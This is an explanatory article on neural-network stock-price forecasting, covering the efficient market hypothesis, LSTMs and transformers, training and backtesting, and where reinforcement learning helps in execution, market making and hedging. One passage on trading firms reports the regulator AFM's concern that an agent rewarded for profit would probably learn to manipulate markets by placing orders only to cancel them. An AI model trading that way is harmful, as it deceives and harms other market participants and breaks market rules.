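# Neural networks for stock-price prediction: why they dominate research on AI in markets and how their reliability is assessed

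## What a stock forecast is and how a neural network makes one

Stock-price prediction is the attempt to estimate, from information available now, what a share or a share index will be worth at a later date, or by how much its value will change. People have tried it with company accounts, price charts and statistical models, and a large body of research now tries it with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a computer fits to past data. Most of this work is supervised forecasting: the researcher pairs the inputs available on each past day with the outcome that followed, and adjusts the weights until the function's output comes close to those outcomes. (Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that maximise reward over time, is a separate approach.)

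### Prices, returns, directions and rankings

Suppose a share closes at $200 on Monday and $203 on Tuesday. On Monday evening, a forecaster might try to predict Tuesday's price, $203, or the return, the percentage change in price, which is (203 − 200) / 200 = 1.5%. A direction forecast is only "up" or "down". A ranking forecast lists shares from highest to lowest expected return, and the order can be perfect even when every forecast return is two percentage points too high.

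A forecast of a stock's return can be converted into a forecast of its direction or price. In *Multimodal Stock Price Prediction* (2025), a study of the Russian market, the sign of the forecast return gives the direction, and multiplying today's price by one plus the forecast return gives the forecast for tomorrow's price. Of the 124 papers that Jiang (2020) sorted by target in *Applications of deep learning in stock market prediction*, 54 forecast a daily value and 52 a daily direction. Definitions of direction vary. *Integration of LSTM Networks in Random Forest Algorithms for Stock Market Trading* (2025) looks ten business days ahead and gives equal weight to the highest, lowest and final closing prices in that window, rather than simply comparing two closing prices. Rankings suit an investor who has to choose among many shares. *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial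 Priors* (2026) forecasts returns over the coming days, uses them to rank stocks and builds a portfolio from the ranking.

Financial economists mostly work with returns rather than prices. Kelly and Xiu (2023) explain in *Financial Machine Learning* that prices often drift without settling around any average, while returns are statistically much steadier. Returns also put a $5 share and a $500 share on the same scale. The drift in prices makes forecasting harder for a network. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using training data that end in September 2021. The index was near 4,500 then and passed 6,000 during the test years, so for much of the test the correct value was higher than any in the training data.

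*Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) tested both price levels and price changes as targets for convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Networks trained to predict the next day's price change had typical errors between 2.36 and 2.37, about the same as a forecast of no change. A small and a large network trained to predict the price level from past prices had errors of 2.55 and 2.68. Scaling and training settings may explain part of that gap, so the result does not rule out price levels as a target, but it shows how easily a network can lose accuracy when predicting them.

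### One index or a panel of stocks

A researcher can follow one series through time, such as the monthly return of the S&P 500, or a panel, meaning many stocks over the same dates. Monthly records of the American market contain only several hundred observations, and Kelly and Xiu point out that after a few research attempts on the same months, nobody can plausibly treat them as unseen. A panel is far larger. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) fitted one function to nearly 30,000 stocks over the 60 years from 1957 to 2016. Its inputs describe a stock (its size, its recent returns, how much of it is traded) without naming the company, so a pattern in one company's history can inform the forecast for another. But stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the returns of a thousand stocks on one day provide less information than a thousand independent observations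 would.

Chang and Lyu (2026), in *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, compared three ways of arranging a panel of 50 stocks with six inputs each. They trained 50 separate networks, one wide network with 300 inputs and 50 outputs, and one pooled network with six inputs that trained on every stock's history in turn. The pooled network had the lowest squared error in both test years, by 2 to 6 per cent.

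### The random walk and the efficient market

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, describes the statistician Maurice Kendall's 1953 study of weekly changes in nineteen British share indices. It looked to Kendall as if "the Demon of Chance drew a random number" each week and added it to the price. This is a random walk, in which each change is independent of earlier changes and comes from the same probability distribution. If prices follow a random walk with no upward drift, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price, which researchers call the persistence forecast.

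The efficient market hypothesis is an economic explanation for such behaviour. Fama defines a market as efficient when prices "fully reflect" the available information. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, and the strong form also covers private information. The hypothesis is less strict than the random walk. It allows shares to earn more than cash on average, as compensation for risk. It also allows large daily price changes to cluster, a tendency Fama notes, though he finds no regular pattern in whether they are rises or falls. The hypothesis rules out a trading rule that uses the available information to earn more than the fair return for the risk.

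Fama's figures for the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, from about 1957 to 1962, illustrate how little past returns help to predict future ones. Eleven of the thirty showed a statistically detectable correlation between one day's return and the next. But a correlation of 0.06, large enough to detect in samples of that size, accounts for only 0.06² = 0.36% of the variation in returns. Sidney Alexander had already tried to trade on such patterns with a "filter" rule, which was to buy after the price rose by a fixed percentage from a low and sell after it fell by the same percentage from a high. In later tests on the Dow stocks, filters of 0.5% to 1.5% earned more than simply holding the shares if trading costs were ignored. Fama and Marshall Blume found that a fee of about 0.1% for each purchase and sale combined, the least that even a member of the exchange had to pay, removed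 the advantage.

Patterns that are cheap to trade also tend to disappear because traders act on them. Suppose that a share reliably rose by 1% every Friday. Traders who noticed would buy on Thursday, pushing up Thursday's price until Friday's gain was gone. John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* that competing traders bid on a signal until the price reflects it. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, conclude that stable forecasting patterns "self-destruct" once many investors find them. Crooked Timber's *Bookblogging* (2009) lists the "weekend effect", a regularity in how prices moved around the weekend, among a handful of such anomalies. Most of them faded soon after their discovery, and most were too small to cover the cost of trading. A pattern can survive if it is smaller than the cost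 of trading it, since nobody would profit from acting on it, or if it is a higher average return that compensates for risk. Anyone who trains a network on returns is therefore looking for a faint pattern that may change while they work.

### From feedforward networks to transformers

The simplest design is the feedforward network. Each unit in its hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as max(0, z), which replaces the sum z with zero if it is negative. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' results. Without the nonlinear function, the network would be equivalent to a linear regression. The function allows the effect of one input to depend on another, so that heavy trading, for example, might affect the forecast only after a fall in the price.

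A feedforward network treats five days of data as one flat list. A recurrent network processes the days in order and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state h, from each day to the next:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ holds the day's inputs, W and U are tables of weights, b is a set of constants, and the function tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. The forecast is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden state. This design is hard to train on long sequences of days, because the effect of an early day on the final error is multiplied by a similar factor at every step. A factor of 0.5 repeated over ten days leaves about a thousandth of the effect, and a factor well above one makes the effect grow extremely large.

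The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with a second set of numbers, the cell state c, and three gates. A gate is a small calculation on the day's inputs and the previous hidden state that gives a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i sets how much of a newly computed candidate c̃ to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result enters the hidden state:

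cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

If the old value is 0.5, the candidate is −1, the forget gate is 0.9 and the input gate is 0.2, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.25. Because the old value is one term in this sum, information can last for many days if the forget gate stays near 1.

Transformers replace the day-by-day chain with attention. For each element of the input, the network computes a score against every other element, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the elements using those weights. A day three months back can therefore affect the forecast as directly as yesterday. An element can be a single day, but two of the transformers that Chang and Lyu tested use longer ones. PatchTST uses short stretches of a series, and iTransformer uses whole series, so its attention weights link one variable to another.

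### Training on squared error

Researchers usually train all these designs in the same way. They compute the mean squared error, which is the average of (actual − forecast)² over the training examples, and then reduce it using gradient descent. This method calculates how fast the error rises as each weight increases (the gradient) and moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

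A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to calculate by hand. Its inputs are the last five daily returns of a stock, in per cent. Each input weight starts at 0.1, the output weight starts at 0.5, and there are no constant terms. The hidden unit computes 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 + 2.0) = 0.2. Because this is positive, max(0, z) leaves it unchanged. The forecast for the sixth day is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1%. The stock falls by 0.4%, so the forecast was 0.5 percentage points too high and the squared error is 0.25. For each input weight, the gradient is 2 × 0.5 (the error) × 0.5 (the output weight) × the input. With a step size of 0.05, the weights change as follows.

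| Day | Return (%) | Old weight | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0750 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.1125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.1250 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0500 |

The same rule moves the output weight from 0.5 to 0.49. On the same five inputs, the network now forecasts 0.018%, and the squared error drops to about 0.175. Real training repeats this many times over thousands of examples and adjusts many more weights. The networks in Chang and Lyu's comparison have between 66 and 817,153 weights.

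Training adjusts the network's weights even if the stock fell because of news that nothing in the previous five days foreshadowed. Over many examples, the adjustments to chance events partly cancel, while the adjustments to a recurring pattern add up. With too few examples or too many weights, the adjustments to chance events do not cancel enough, and the network fits accidents of the past, which is called overfitting. A low error on the training data is not enough to detect it.

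### Training, validation and test data

Researchers therefore divide the history into three consecutive periods. They fit the weights on the training period, then use the validation period to compare settings, such as the number of layers or the step size, and to decide when to stop training. They use the test period only for the final measurement. Sitaula and Opitz, whose data run from January 2006 to July 2025, tested on the last 20 per cent of days, about 966, and used the last tenth of the training period for validation.

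Chronological order matters because neighbouring examples overlap. Two five-day windows that start one day apart share four days, so a random shuffle would put near-copies of the test examples into the training data. Some researchers also leave a gap between the training and test periods.

With a single split, the network's training data becomes more out of date as the test period goes on. Chang and Lyu instead used a walk-forward design. They trained on data to the end of 2020, validated on 2021 and tested on 2022, then moved everything forward a year and trained again. The training window can grow each time, or it can roll, dropping the oldest data, which makes sense if the market has changed. Akşehir and Kılıç (2024), in *Analyzing the critical steps in deep learning-based stock forecasting*, judge that a moving window often gives more realistic results than a single split.

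### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

Researchers estimate what a forecast would have been worth to an investor by running a backtest, which simulates how a trading rule would have done on past data. Alexander's filter test was an early backtest. One simple trading rule is to hold the stock when the forecast return is positive and hold cash otherwise, with a cost of 0.1% for each purchase or sale and, for simplicity, no interest on cash.

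| Month | Forecast (%) | Actual return (%) | Position | Result after costs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | buy | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | keep | −1.0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.0 | sell | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | buy | 2.9 |

The average result is 0.925% a month. An average doesn't account for risk, so researchers usually report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The standard deviation here is 1.79 points and the risk-free rate is zero, so the ratio is 0.925 / 1.79 = 0.52. An investor who bought in month 1 and held throughout would have had a ratio of 0.20. The whole difference comes from correctly forecasting the sign of the return in month 3, which avoided a loss, and four months are far too few to tell skill from luck.

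Published Sharpe ratios are normally annual. Researchers convert a monthly ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 12, which assumes that the months are independent. One portfolio in Kelly and Xiu's survey earned an average of 1.04% a month with a standard deviation of 5.36 percentage points, so its annual ratio is 1.04 / 5.36 × √12 = 0.67. Gu and colleagues report an annual ratio of 0.51 for holding the S&P 500 and 0.77 for moving in and out of it based on a neural network's forecasts.

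The usual trading rule for a group of stocks is long/short. Chang and Lyu's simulated investor ranks 50 stocks by forecast return each day, buys the top ten and sells the bottom ten short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. The investor trades only on days when all ten top forecasts are positive and all ten bottom ones are negative. Each trade costs half the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices. Like most backtests, this one uses the recorded prices, although a large enough order would have moved them.

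## How far neural-network forecasting leads the research, and what makes it easy to do

One trading system can combine neural networks, reinforcement learning and opponent modelling, although lists of AI methods for markets often present them as alternatives. A neural network is a kind of function, reinforcement learning is a way of training a function, and opponent modelling means representing what particular other agents know, want or will do.

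### Functions, training methods and what a model represents

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers, Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) explain that the learner receives "correct answers" in supervised learning but only rewards, such as profit minus trading costs, in reinforcement learning.

Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state of the market. If there are few states, the estimates fit in a table and Q-learning doesn't need a network. But six inputs with ten levels each give a million states, so researchers usually replace the table with a function that computes the estimates. Neural networks are the most popular choice for this function, according to Halperin and colleagues, and the combination is called deep reinforcement learning. Supervised forecasting doesn't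 require a network either, since a linear regression can learn from past returns.

| Example | Function | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast | Weighted sum | Supervised | Tomorrow's return |
| LSTM forecast | Neural network | Supervised | Tomorrow's return |
| Q-learning with a table | Table | Reinforcement | Value of buying, holding or selling |
| Deep Q-network | Neural network | Reinforcement | Value of buying, holding or selling |
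| Opponent model | Neural network | Supervised | A particular trader's next order |

The useful contrast is therefore between supervised forecasting and either training an agent to trade or modelling other traders. Forecasting research can still end in trades. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) describes the usual pattern as a forecast followed by a separate trading rule, as in the backtests discussed earlier.

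### Counting the papers

For *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Stock Market Trading* (2021), Ferreira, Gandomi and Cardoso searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 2,326 papers on AI and financial investment from 1995 to 2019. Narrower searches returned 1,719 papers on forecasting the stock market with machine learning, 693 on portfolio optimisation (deciding how much of each asset to hold) and 289 on sentiment analysis (measuring the mood of news and social media posts). These add up to more than 2,326 because some papers belong to more than one group. Forecasting accounts for about 74% of the 2,326 papers, but many of the forecasting papers that Ferreira and colleagues describe used methods other than neural networks, such as support vector machines and genetic algorithms. Reinforcement learning and opponent modelling have no category of their own, so it isn't possible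 to tell from these figures how far they were behind forecasting.

The share is almost the same in a newer collection of papers that all used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management*, Reis, Serra and Gama (2025) classified 612 papers from 2018 to 2023. They put 449 under price forecasting, 98 under portfolio management, 48 under algorithmic trading and 17 under factor investing, which builds portfolios around characteristics associated with higher returns. However, their search terms included "price forecasting" but not "reinforcement learning".

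Much of this forecasting was also not about stocks. Electricity prices account for 29% of the 449 papers, and only a third of the rest concern stocks, which leaves about 106. The same calculation gives about 83 portfolio papers on stocks, so forecasting's lead is much narrower for stocks alone than the overall 449 to 98. However, forecasting is also common within the other categories. In algorithmic trading, Reis and colleagues found that 27 of 46 papers used deep reinforcement learning, while the other 19 forecast prices and then applied trading rules.

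Łaniewski and Ślepaczuk (2024), in *Enhancing literature review with LLM and NLP methods. Algorithmic trading case*, reviewed research on trading rather than prediction. They filtered 136 million papers down to 14,342, published between 1956 and early 2020. Linear models make up more than half of the methods in the whole collection, but machine learning overtook them in 2019. They also used software to group the papers by subject. In a group of 176 papers on neural-network trading, they counted neural networks 80 times and two related techniques, reinforcement learning and imitation learning, 62 times combined.

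The lead looks so small there for several reasons. The search terms were phrases such as "investment strategy" and "high-frequency trading", so the search could easily miss a paper that only forecast prices. Łaniewski and Ślepaczuk also chose this group for closer study because it best matched a list of queries, one of which was "reinforcement learning". A paper about a deep reinforcement-learning agent can also count toward both methods. The gap is wider in their tally of which method performed best. They used ChatGPT to identify the best model from the full text of 146 of the papers, and the result was some form of neural network in 57 and reinforcement learning in 11. That tally also partly measures popularity, because a method can only rank best in papers that test it.

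More recent figures mostly cover one approach at a time. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 articles from 2017 to 2025. Pippas and colleagues also reviewed 167 articles, published from 1996 to 2022, with only 27.5% appearing before 2016. Neither review is a complete count, and both extend beyond stocks, so the ratio of 1,719 to 167 would be meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Stock Prediction* (Chin, Lobo Marques and Lin, 2024) analyses 525 articles from 1991 to 2024. The methods it highlights include neural networks, LSTMs, random forests (which average many decision trees) and support vector machines. Reinforcement learning is not among them, as one would expect in a review of papers about prediction. Forecasting clearly leads, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what the reviewer searched for.

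### What makes forecasting convenient

Forecasting is easy to do mainly because every past day supplies a label, the correct answer that supervised learning needs. Ten years of daily prices for one share provide about 2,500 labels, with no labelling by hand. Training an agent to trade is harder because it requires data on the effects of the agent's own actions, and the price history doesn't contain the effects of orders the agent never placed. Halperin and colleagues give the example of selling 100,000 shares within an hour. Selling quickly may push the price down, while selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to other price changes. The agent has to try different speeds to learn the best one from experience.

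Training a trading agent in a real market is expensive because, as Hoque and colleagues point out, its bad decisions while it explores lose real money. Researchers can build a simulated market instead, but the agent may then learn habits that work only in the simulation. They can also assume that the investor is too small to affect prices, which Pippas and colleagues list among the common simplifications. Under that assumption, they can calculate from the price history what every possible trade would have earned. Trading can then come close to being a forecasting problem, and forecasting loses much of its advantage in available labels. Opponent modelling has a more basic difficulty because its labels would be the actions of particular traders, whom public price data do not identify.

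Daily returns are mostly noise, so 2,500 of them, used as labels, contain far less information than 2,500 labelled photographs. This hurts reinforcement learning more than forecasting, because reinforcement-learning algorithms typically need many more examples, a problem that Pippas and colleagues call sample inefficiency.

Daily price data are also free. Reis and colleagues note that public databases of stock prices normally offer nothing more frequent, and 65.1% of the forecasting papers in their review used only historical price and volume data. Of the 146 full texts that Łaniewski and Ślepaczuk examined, 73 used daily data and 37 used data from within the day. Many reinforcement-learning agents train on the same free prices, but the cost of data matters more for the uses that suit these agents best. Hoque and colleagues report the strongest results for reinforcement learning in market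 making, which means continually offering to buy and to sell and earning the gap between the two prices. A market maker needs the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price, and daily closing prices don't include it.

A forecast is also easy to score. Researchers can report the same squared error they used to train the network. To score a trading agent, they have to decide how to model trading costs, how heavily to penalise risk and whether orders move the price. Papers that make different choices are hard to compare, and Hoque and colleagues call for standard benchmarks. Reis and colleagues found that only 30 of the 48 algorithmic-trading papers reported a Sharpe ratio.

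A forecast's error is easy to measure, but a smaller error doesn't always mean a more profitable forecast. Suppose a stock rises by 0.1%. A forecast of −0.1% is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but an investor who acts on it by selling short loses money. A forecast of 1% is off by 0.9 points, yet an investor who acts on it by buying makes a gain before trading costs. Pippas and colleagues consider this mismatch one of the main arguments for reinforcement learning, which can use the Sharpe ratio itself as the reward. In principle, researchers can also train a forecasting network on a measure closer to profit, but this seems to be rare. Among the papers that Łaniewski and Ślepaczuk read in full, 28 used some version of mean squared error for training, 8 used its square root, and only 4 used a measure related to the Sharpe ratio.

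Finally, forecasters can borrow methods from other fields with little adjustment. A series of returns, like a sentence, is an ordered list of items, so LSTMs and transformers accept either. *Research Progress and Trends of Deep Learning in Stock Price Prediction* (2026) traces the field's development from LSTMs to transformers. Convolutional networks, developed largely for images, need a grid of numbers. One study that Ferreira and colleagues describe built such a grid from 120 days of prices, trading volumes, futures and options. The most frequent outlet in Ferreira and colleagues' collection was *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, with 180 papers, which fits with this borrowing.

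Researchers applying reinforcement learning to finance have borrowed methods in the same way. Pippas and colleagues attribute its growth in the field mainly to deep Q-networks, which had already succeeded at video games. But unlike a game, which can be replayed millions of times under the same rules, a market has a single history. A sentence also has far more regular structure than a series of returns, so an architecture's success with language is weak evidence that it will forecast stocks. Borrowed methods help explain the growth of both forecasting and reinforcement-learning research, but forecasting's labels and simple scores do more to explain why it is ahead.

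### Popularity and success

These conveniences would produce a large literature even if the forecasts were useless, so the number of papers is weak evidence of how well forecasting works. The way researchers test their forecasts also suggests that convenience has played a large part in forecasting's popularity. In Reis and colleagues' review, only 4% of forecasting papers included a comparison with a trivial alternative such as the persistence forecast. If researchers had settled on forecasting because it worked, they would probably show routinely that their networks beat such alternatives.

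Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian (2021), in *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making*, compared 27 published experiments with the record of real investment funds run by AI. Researchers claimed high accuracy in virtually all the experiments. In nine, they reported how often the model predicted the direction of prices correctly, and the results fell into two groups, one mostly between 50% and 62% and the other between 70% and 86%. In at least 15 of the 27, they tried more than one version of the model in the test phase, so a reported success could simply be the result of the luckiest version. Funds in which AI made the main investment decisions were few and small, and Buczynski and colleagues found a conspicuous lack of well-known successes.

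This is a reason to doubt the published accuracy figures, but it is weaker evidence against forecasting itself. Buczynski and colleagues excluded firms that use AI as one tool among several, and a modest but real forecasting advantage might be most useful to those firms. A firm with a profitable model also has good reason to keep it secret.

### What trading firms use

Some of the best public evidence about such firms comes from *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial regulator, AFM. In 2022, the regulator surveyed and interviewed a sample of firms that trade at high frequency with their own money. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures contained some machine learning. Almost all of it was supervised learning that predicted a price, with models ranging from linear regression to neural networks. None used reinforcement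 learning, though most firms thought it might become promising.

Like most researchers, these firms trained a model to forecast and attached a rule that turned the forecast into an order. But their forecasts were very different from the typical published forecast. The models had hundreds or thousands of inputs, mainly from the order book, and most of the data covered intervals from less than a second to a few minutes. The firms also updated the weights regularly. Of the 27 experiments that Buczynski and colleagues reviewed, 15 forecast a whole market index. Two-thirds of the forecasting papers in Reis and colleagues' review predicted only the next step, often the next day. A firm's success at predicting the next second is weak evidence that a network can predict tomorrow's close from free daily prices.

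Firms may also prefer forecasting because it gives them more control. In the systems AFM examined, programmers had fixed which actions could follow a prediction, such as sending, changing or cancelling an order. A reinforcement-learning agent instead chooses among its permitted actions. AFM thinks that if other algorithms were easy to mislead, an agent rewarded for profit would probably learn to manipulate the market, for example by placing orders only to cancel them. Some of the firms shared this concern.

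AFM warned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings could soon be out of date. Newer surveys cover more of the industry in less detail. AFM surveyed 323 institutions for *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) and found that 53% used AI or aimed to within a year, mainly to analyse data and process information. Firms trading with their own money also used it to predict prices and optimise trading strategies. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide and found that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026). They used it widely for research and analysis but very little for constructing portfolios or executing trades.

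## When reinforcement learning adds something to forecasting

Reinforcement learning treats trading as a series of linked decisions. The state is what the agent knows when it decides, the action is its trade, the reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents*, Singh, Sharma and Pant (2026) trained agents to trade the shares of five large Indian companies. The state includes the agent's cash and shareholdings, the share prices, several indicators calculated from past prices and a score for the tone of the day's news. The agent buys, sells or holds each company's shares, and in the simplest version its reward is the change in the combined value of its cash and shares.

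Planning over many steps makes a difference only if today's trade changes what later trades can earn.

### A small trader who pays no costs

Suppose an investor can hold up to $1,000 of one share, trades for free and is too small to move the price. If wₜ is the amount held after day t and rₜ₊₁ is the next day's return, the total profit over T days is

w₀r₁ + w₁r₂ + … + wₜ₋₁rₜ, with t = T in the last term.

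On day t, the expected value of the next term is wₜ times the forecast return. The choice of wₜ doesn't affect any other term, because it doesn't change later prices and the investor can switch to any other position the next day for free. The T-day problem therefore splits into T separate one-day problems, each solved by holding $1,000 when the forecast return is positive and nothing when it is negative.

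An investor who dislikes risk can subtract a penalty for variance from each day's reward. If w is now the fraction of wealth in the share, m the forecast return, s its standard deviation and γ the strength of the dislike, the day's score is wm − (γ/2)w²s². This is highest at w = m/(γs²). With m = 0.05%, s = 1% and γ = 10, the investor puts half of their wealth in the share. The best position now depends on the spread of the forecast as well as its average, but still only on the next day's return. At best, reinforcement learning would rediscover this rule. (A Sharpe ratio measured over a whole year does link the days, because its denominator depends on all the returns together.)

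The agent also has nothing to gain from exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior in order to learn their effects. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains why exploration is normally necessary. Suppose the better of two options succeeds three times in four. A learner that tries each once and then always repeats the one with the better record has a 1/4 chance of abandoning the better option for good. But if the learner also saw the result the other option would have given each time, it could fit the data as in supervised learning. A small trader can do this because, once a share has risen by 2%, anyone can calculate what holding $0, $500 or $1,000 of it would have earned.

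Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a general version of this point for problems in which all the uncertainty comes from an outside process, such as prices, that the agent's actions cannot influence. A single record of that process is enough to evaluate any policy, and a learner that never explores still converges on the best policy. The result holds only if the agent knows in advance how its actions change its position and its reward. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, note that most studies of portfolio management make the assumptions under which exploration is unnecessary.

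### Trading costs and the current position

Now suppose that each purchase or sale costs 0.1% of its value, and that the forecast return is 0.08% for each of the next three days. An investor in cash who looks only one day ahead doesn't buy, because the fee is larger than the gain. Buying and holding for three days would earn 0.24% and cost 0.2% in fees, leaving a small profit. An investor who already owns the share should keep it. The best action therefore depends on the current position and on forecasts beyond tomorrow, so both belong in the state.

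*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) works out the best trading policy when returns are predictable and the cost of a trade rises with the square of its size. Each day, the investor moves only part of the way from the current position towards a target. Someone who holds $200 and has a target of $1,000 might buy $200 today and reconsider tomorrow. The investor can calculate this policy from a forecast and the known trading cost, without trial and error. Trading costs are a reason to plan ahead, but they don't make exploration useful, because the investor can still use the price history to calculate what any series of trades would have earned after costs.

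The gain from planning can also be small. *A Deep Neural Network Algorithm for Linear-Quadratic Portfolio Optimization* (2023) compared a network that plans over many periods with a rule that looks one period ahead. Planning added one to two percentage points to an annual return of roughly 10% on synthetic data, and about 0.11 points on real data.

### Splitting a large order

A large investor faces a different problem, market impact, which is the price change caused by one's own trading. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The fitted formula is

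impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / day's trading volume),

where c is 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. If a share's daily volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves its price by about 0.14%, or 0.07% with the corrected figure. An order four times as large moves it twice as far. Vasaikar had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous data. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, used Tokyo data that identify who traded, and also found impact growing with roughly the square root of order size.

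A simplified example shows why impact creates a sequential problem. An investor has to sell 6,000 shares, priced at $100, in three rounds. Every 1,000 shares sold in a round lower the price for that whole round by $0.10, and half of any fall disappears before the next round. (Making impact proportional to size keeps the arithmetic easy.)

| Shares sold in each round | Prices received | Cost of impact |
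|---|---|---|
| 6,000 / 0 / 0 | $99.40 | $3,600 |
| 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | $99.80, $99.70, $99.65 | $1,700 |
| 0 / 0 / 6,000 | $99.40 | $3,600 |

A seller who minimised the cost of each round separately would choose the last row. Selling nothing costs nothing in rounds one and two, but the seller must then sell the whole order at once to meet the deadline. Splitting the order evenly costs less than half as much.

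The best action also depends on what has happened so far. If the investor sells 4,000 shares in round one, the price is still $0.20 too low when round two begins. The cheapest way to sell the other 2,000 is then to sell about 667 in round two and 1,333 in round three. If new buyers have already closed the gap, the cheapest way is to sell 1,000 in each round. Waiting is also risky. If the price can move by $0.50 either way between rounds, an investor with 4,000 unsold shares could gain or lose $2,000, more than the entire impact cost of the even split.

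Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published a standard solution to this trade-off in 2001. Their schedules balance cost against risk when impact is proportional to order size, as *RL-Exec* (2025) explains. An investor who knows the impact formula can calculate the schedule without reinforcement learning, which becomes useful when the market's response is unknown or keeps changing. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) separates the direct impact of using up orders already waiting in the market from the indirect impact of other traders' reactions. Timing also matters, because the impact of each small order faded gradually after the trade in the Tokyo data analysed in *The "double" square-root law* (2025).

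Bai and colleagues describe an agent that started from the Almgren–Chriss schedule, learned to speed up or slow down according to market conditions, and reduced trading costs by 10.3%. Another agent was profitable in a real market, an encouraging result, but the test lasted only five days. Bai and colleagues also found that many studies of order execution replay historical prices as if the agent's orders had no impact on them, which leaves out the main reason for using reinforcement learning. *RL-Exec* adds an impact formula to its replays of Bitcoin trading, so its agent's advantage over selling in equal slices depends partly on the formula's accuracy.

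### Inventory and hedging

A market maker might offer to buy 100 shares at $99.95 and sell 100 at $100.05. If other traders accept both offers, the market maker earns $10. If someone accepts only the offer to buy and the price then drops to $99.50, the market maker loses $45 on the shares. To reduce this inventory risk, the market maker can lower both quotes after a purchase, which makes the next sale more likely but less profitable. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) traces mathematical solutions to this problem back to 1981. Exploration, which here means trying different quotes, can be useful because past data don't show whether anyone would have accepted a quote that the market maker never posted.

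The agent in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept its average inventory close to zero in three simulated markets. It profited by quoting both buy and sell prices rather than by betting on the direction of the price. Many other agents are not rewarded for keeping their inventory low. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers often reward profit alone, although some subtract a penalty for holding inventory.

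In hedging, too, each decision affects later ones. A bank that has sold an option to buy a share loses money if the share price rises, so it holds some of the shares as protection. The right number changes with the share price, and the bank has to balance the expense of adjusting its holding often against the risk of adjusting it rarely. Agents in *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) learned to leave the hedge alone while it was close enough to the ideal.

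*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent with a standard method that hedges against changes in both the share price and its volatility. In simulation, the two did equally well at ordinary trading costs, and the agent outperformed the standard method as costs rose. This is what we would expect if planning is worthwhile because of trading costs. On historical S&P 500 options, the agent's profits and losses varied less than the standard method's, at similar trading costs.

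### Why training is hard

A trading agent has only one noisy price history to learn from. It can practice on that history many times, but repetition adds no new market events, and the replayed prices don't react to the agent's orders. A simulated market can react, but its designers have to make assumptions about how other traders behave, and those traders may be learning too.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the agent's random exploration. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), one reinforcement-learning method had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another on the same test data. The problem also occurs outside finance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of video-game agents in which comparisons based on five runs per game would falsely show an improvement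 more than half the time. Reporting only the best seed would make such errors more likely.

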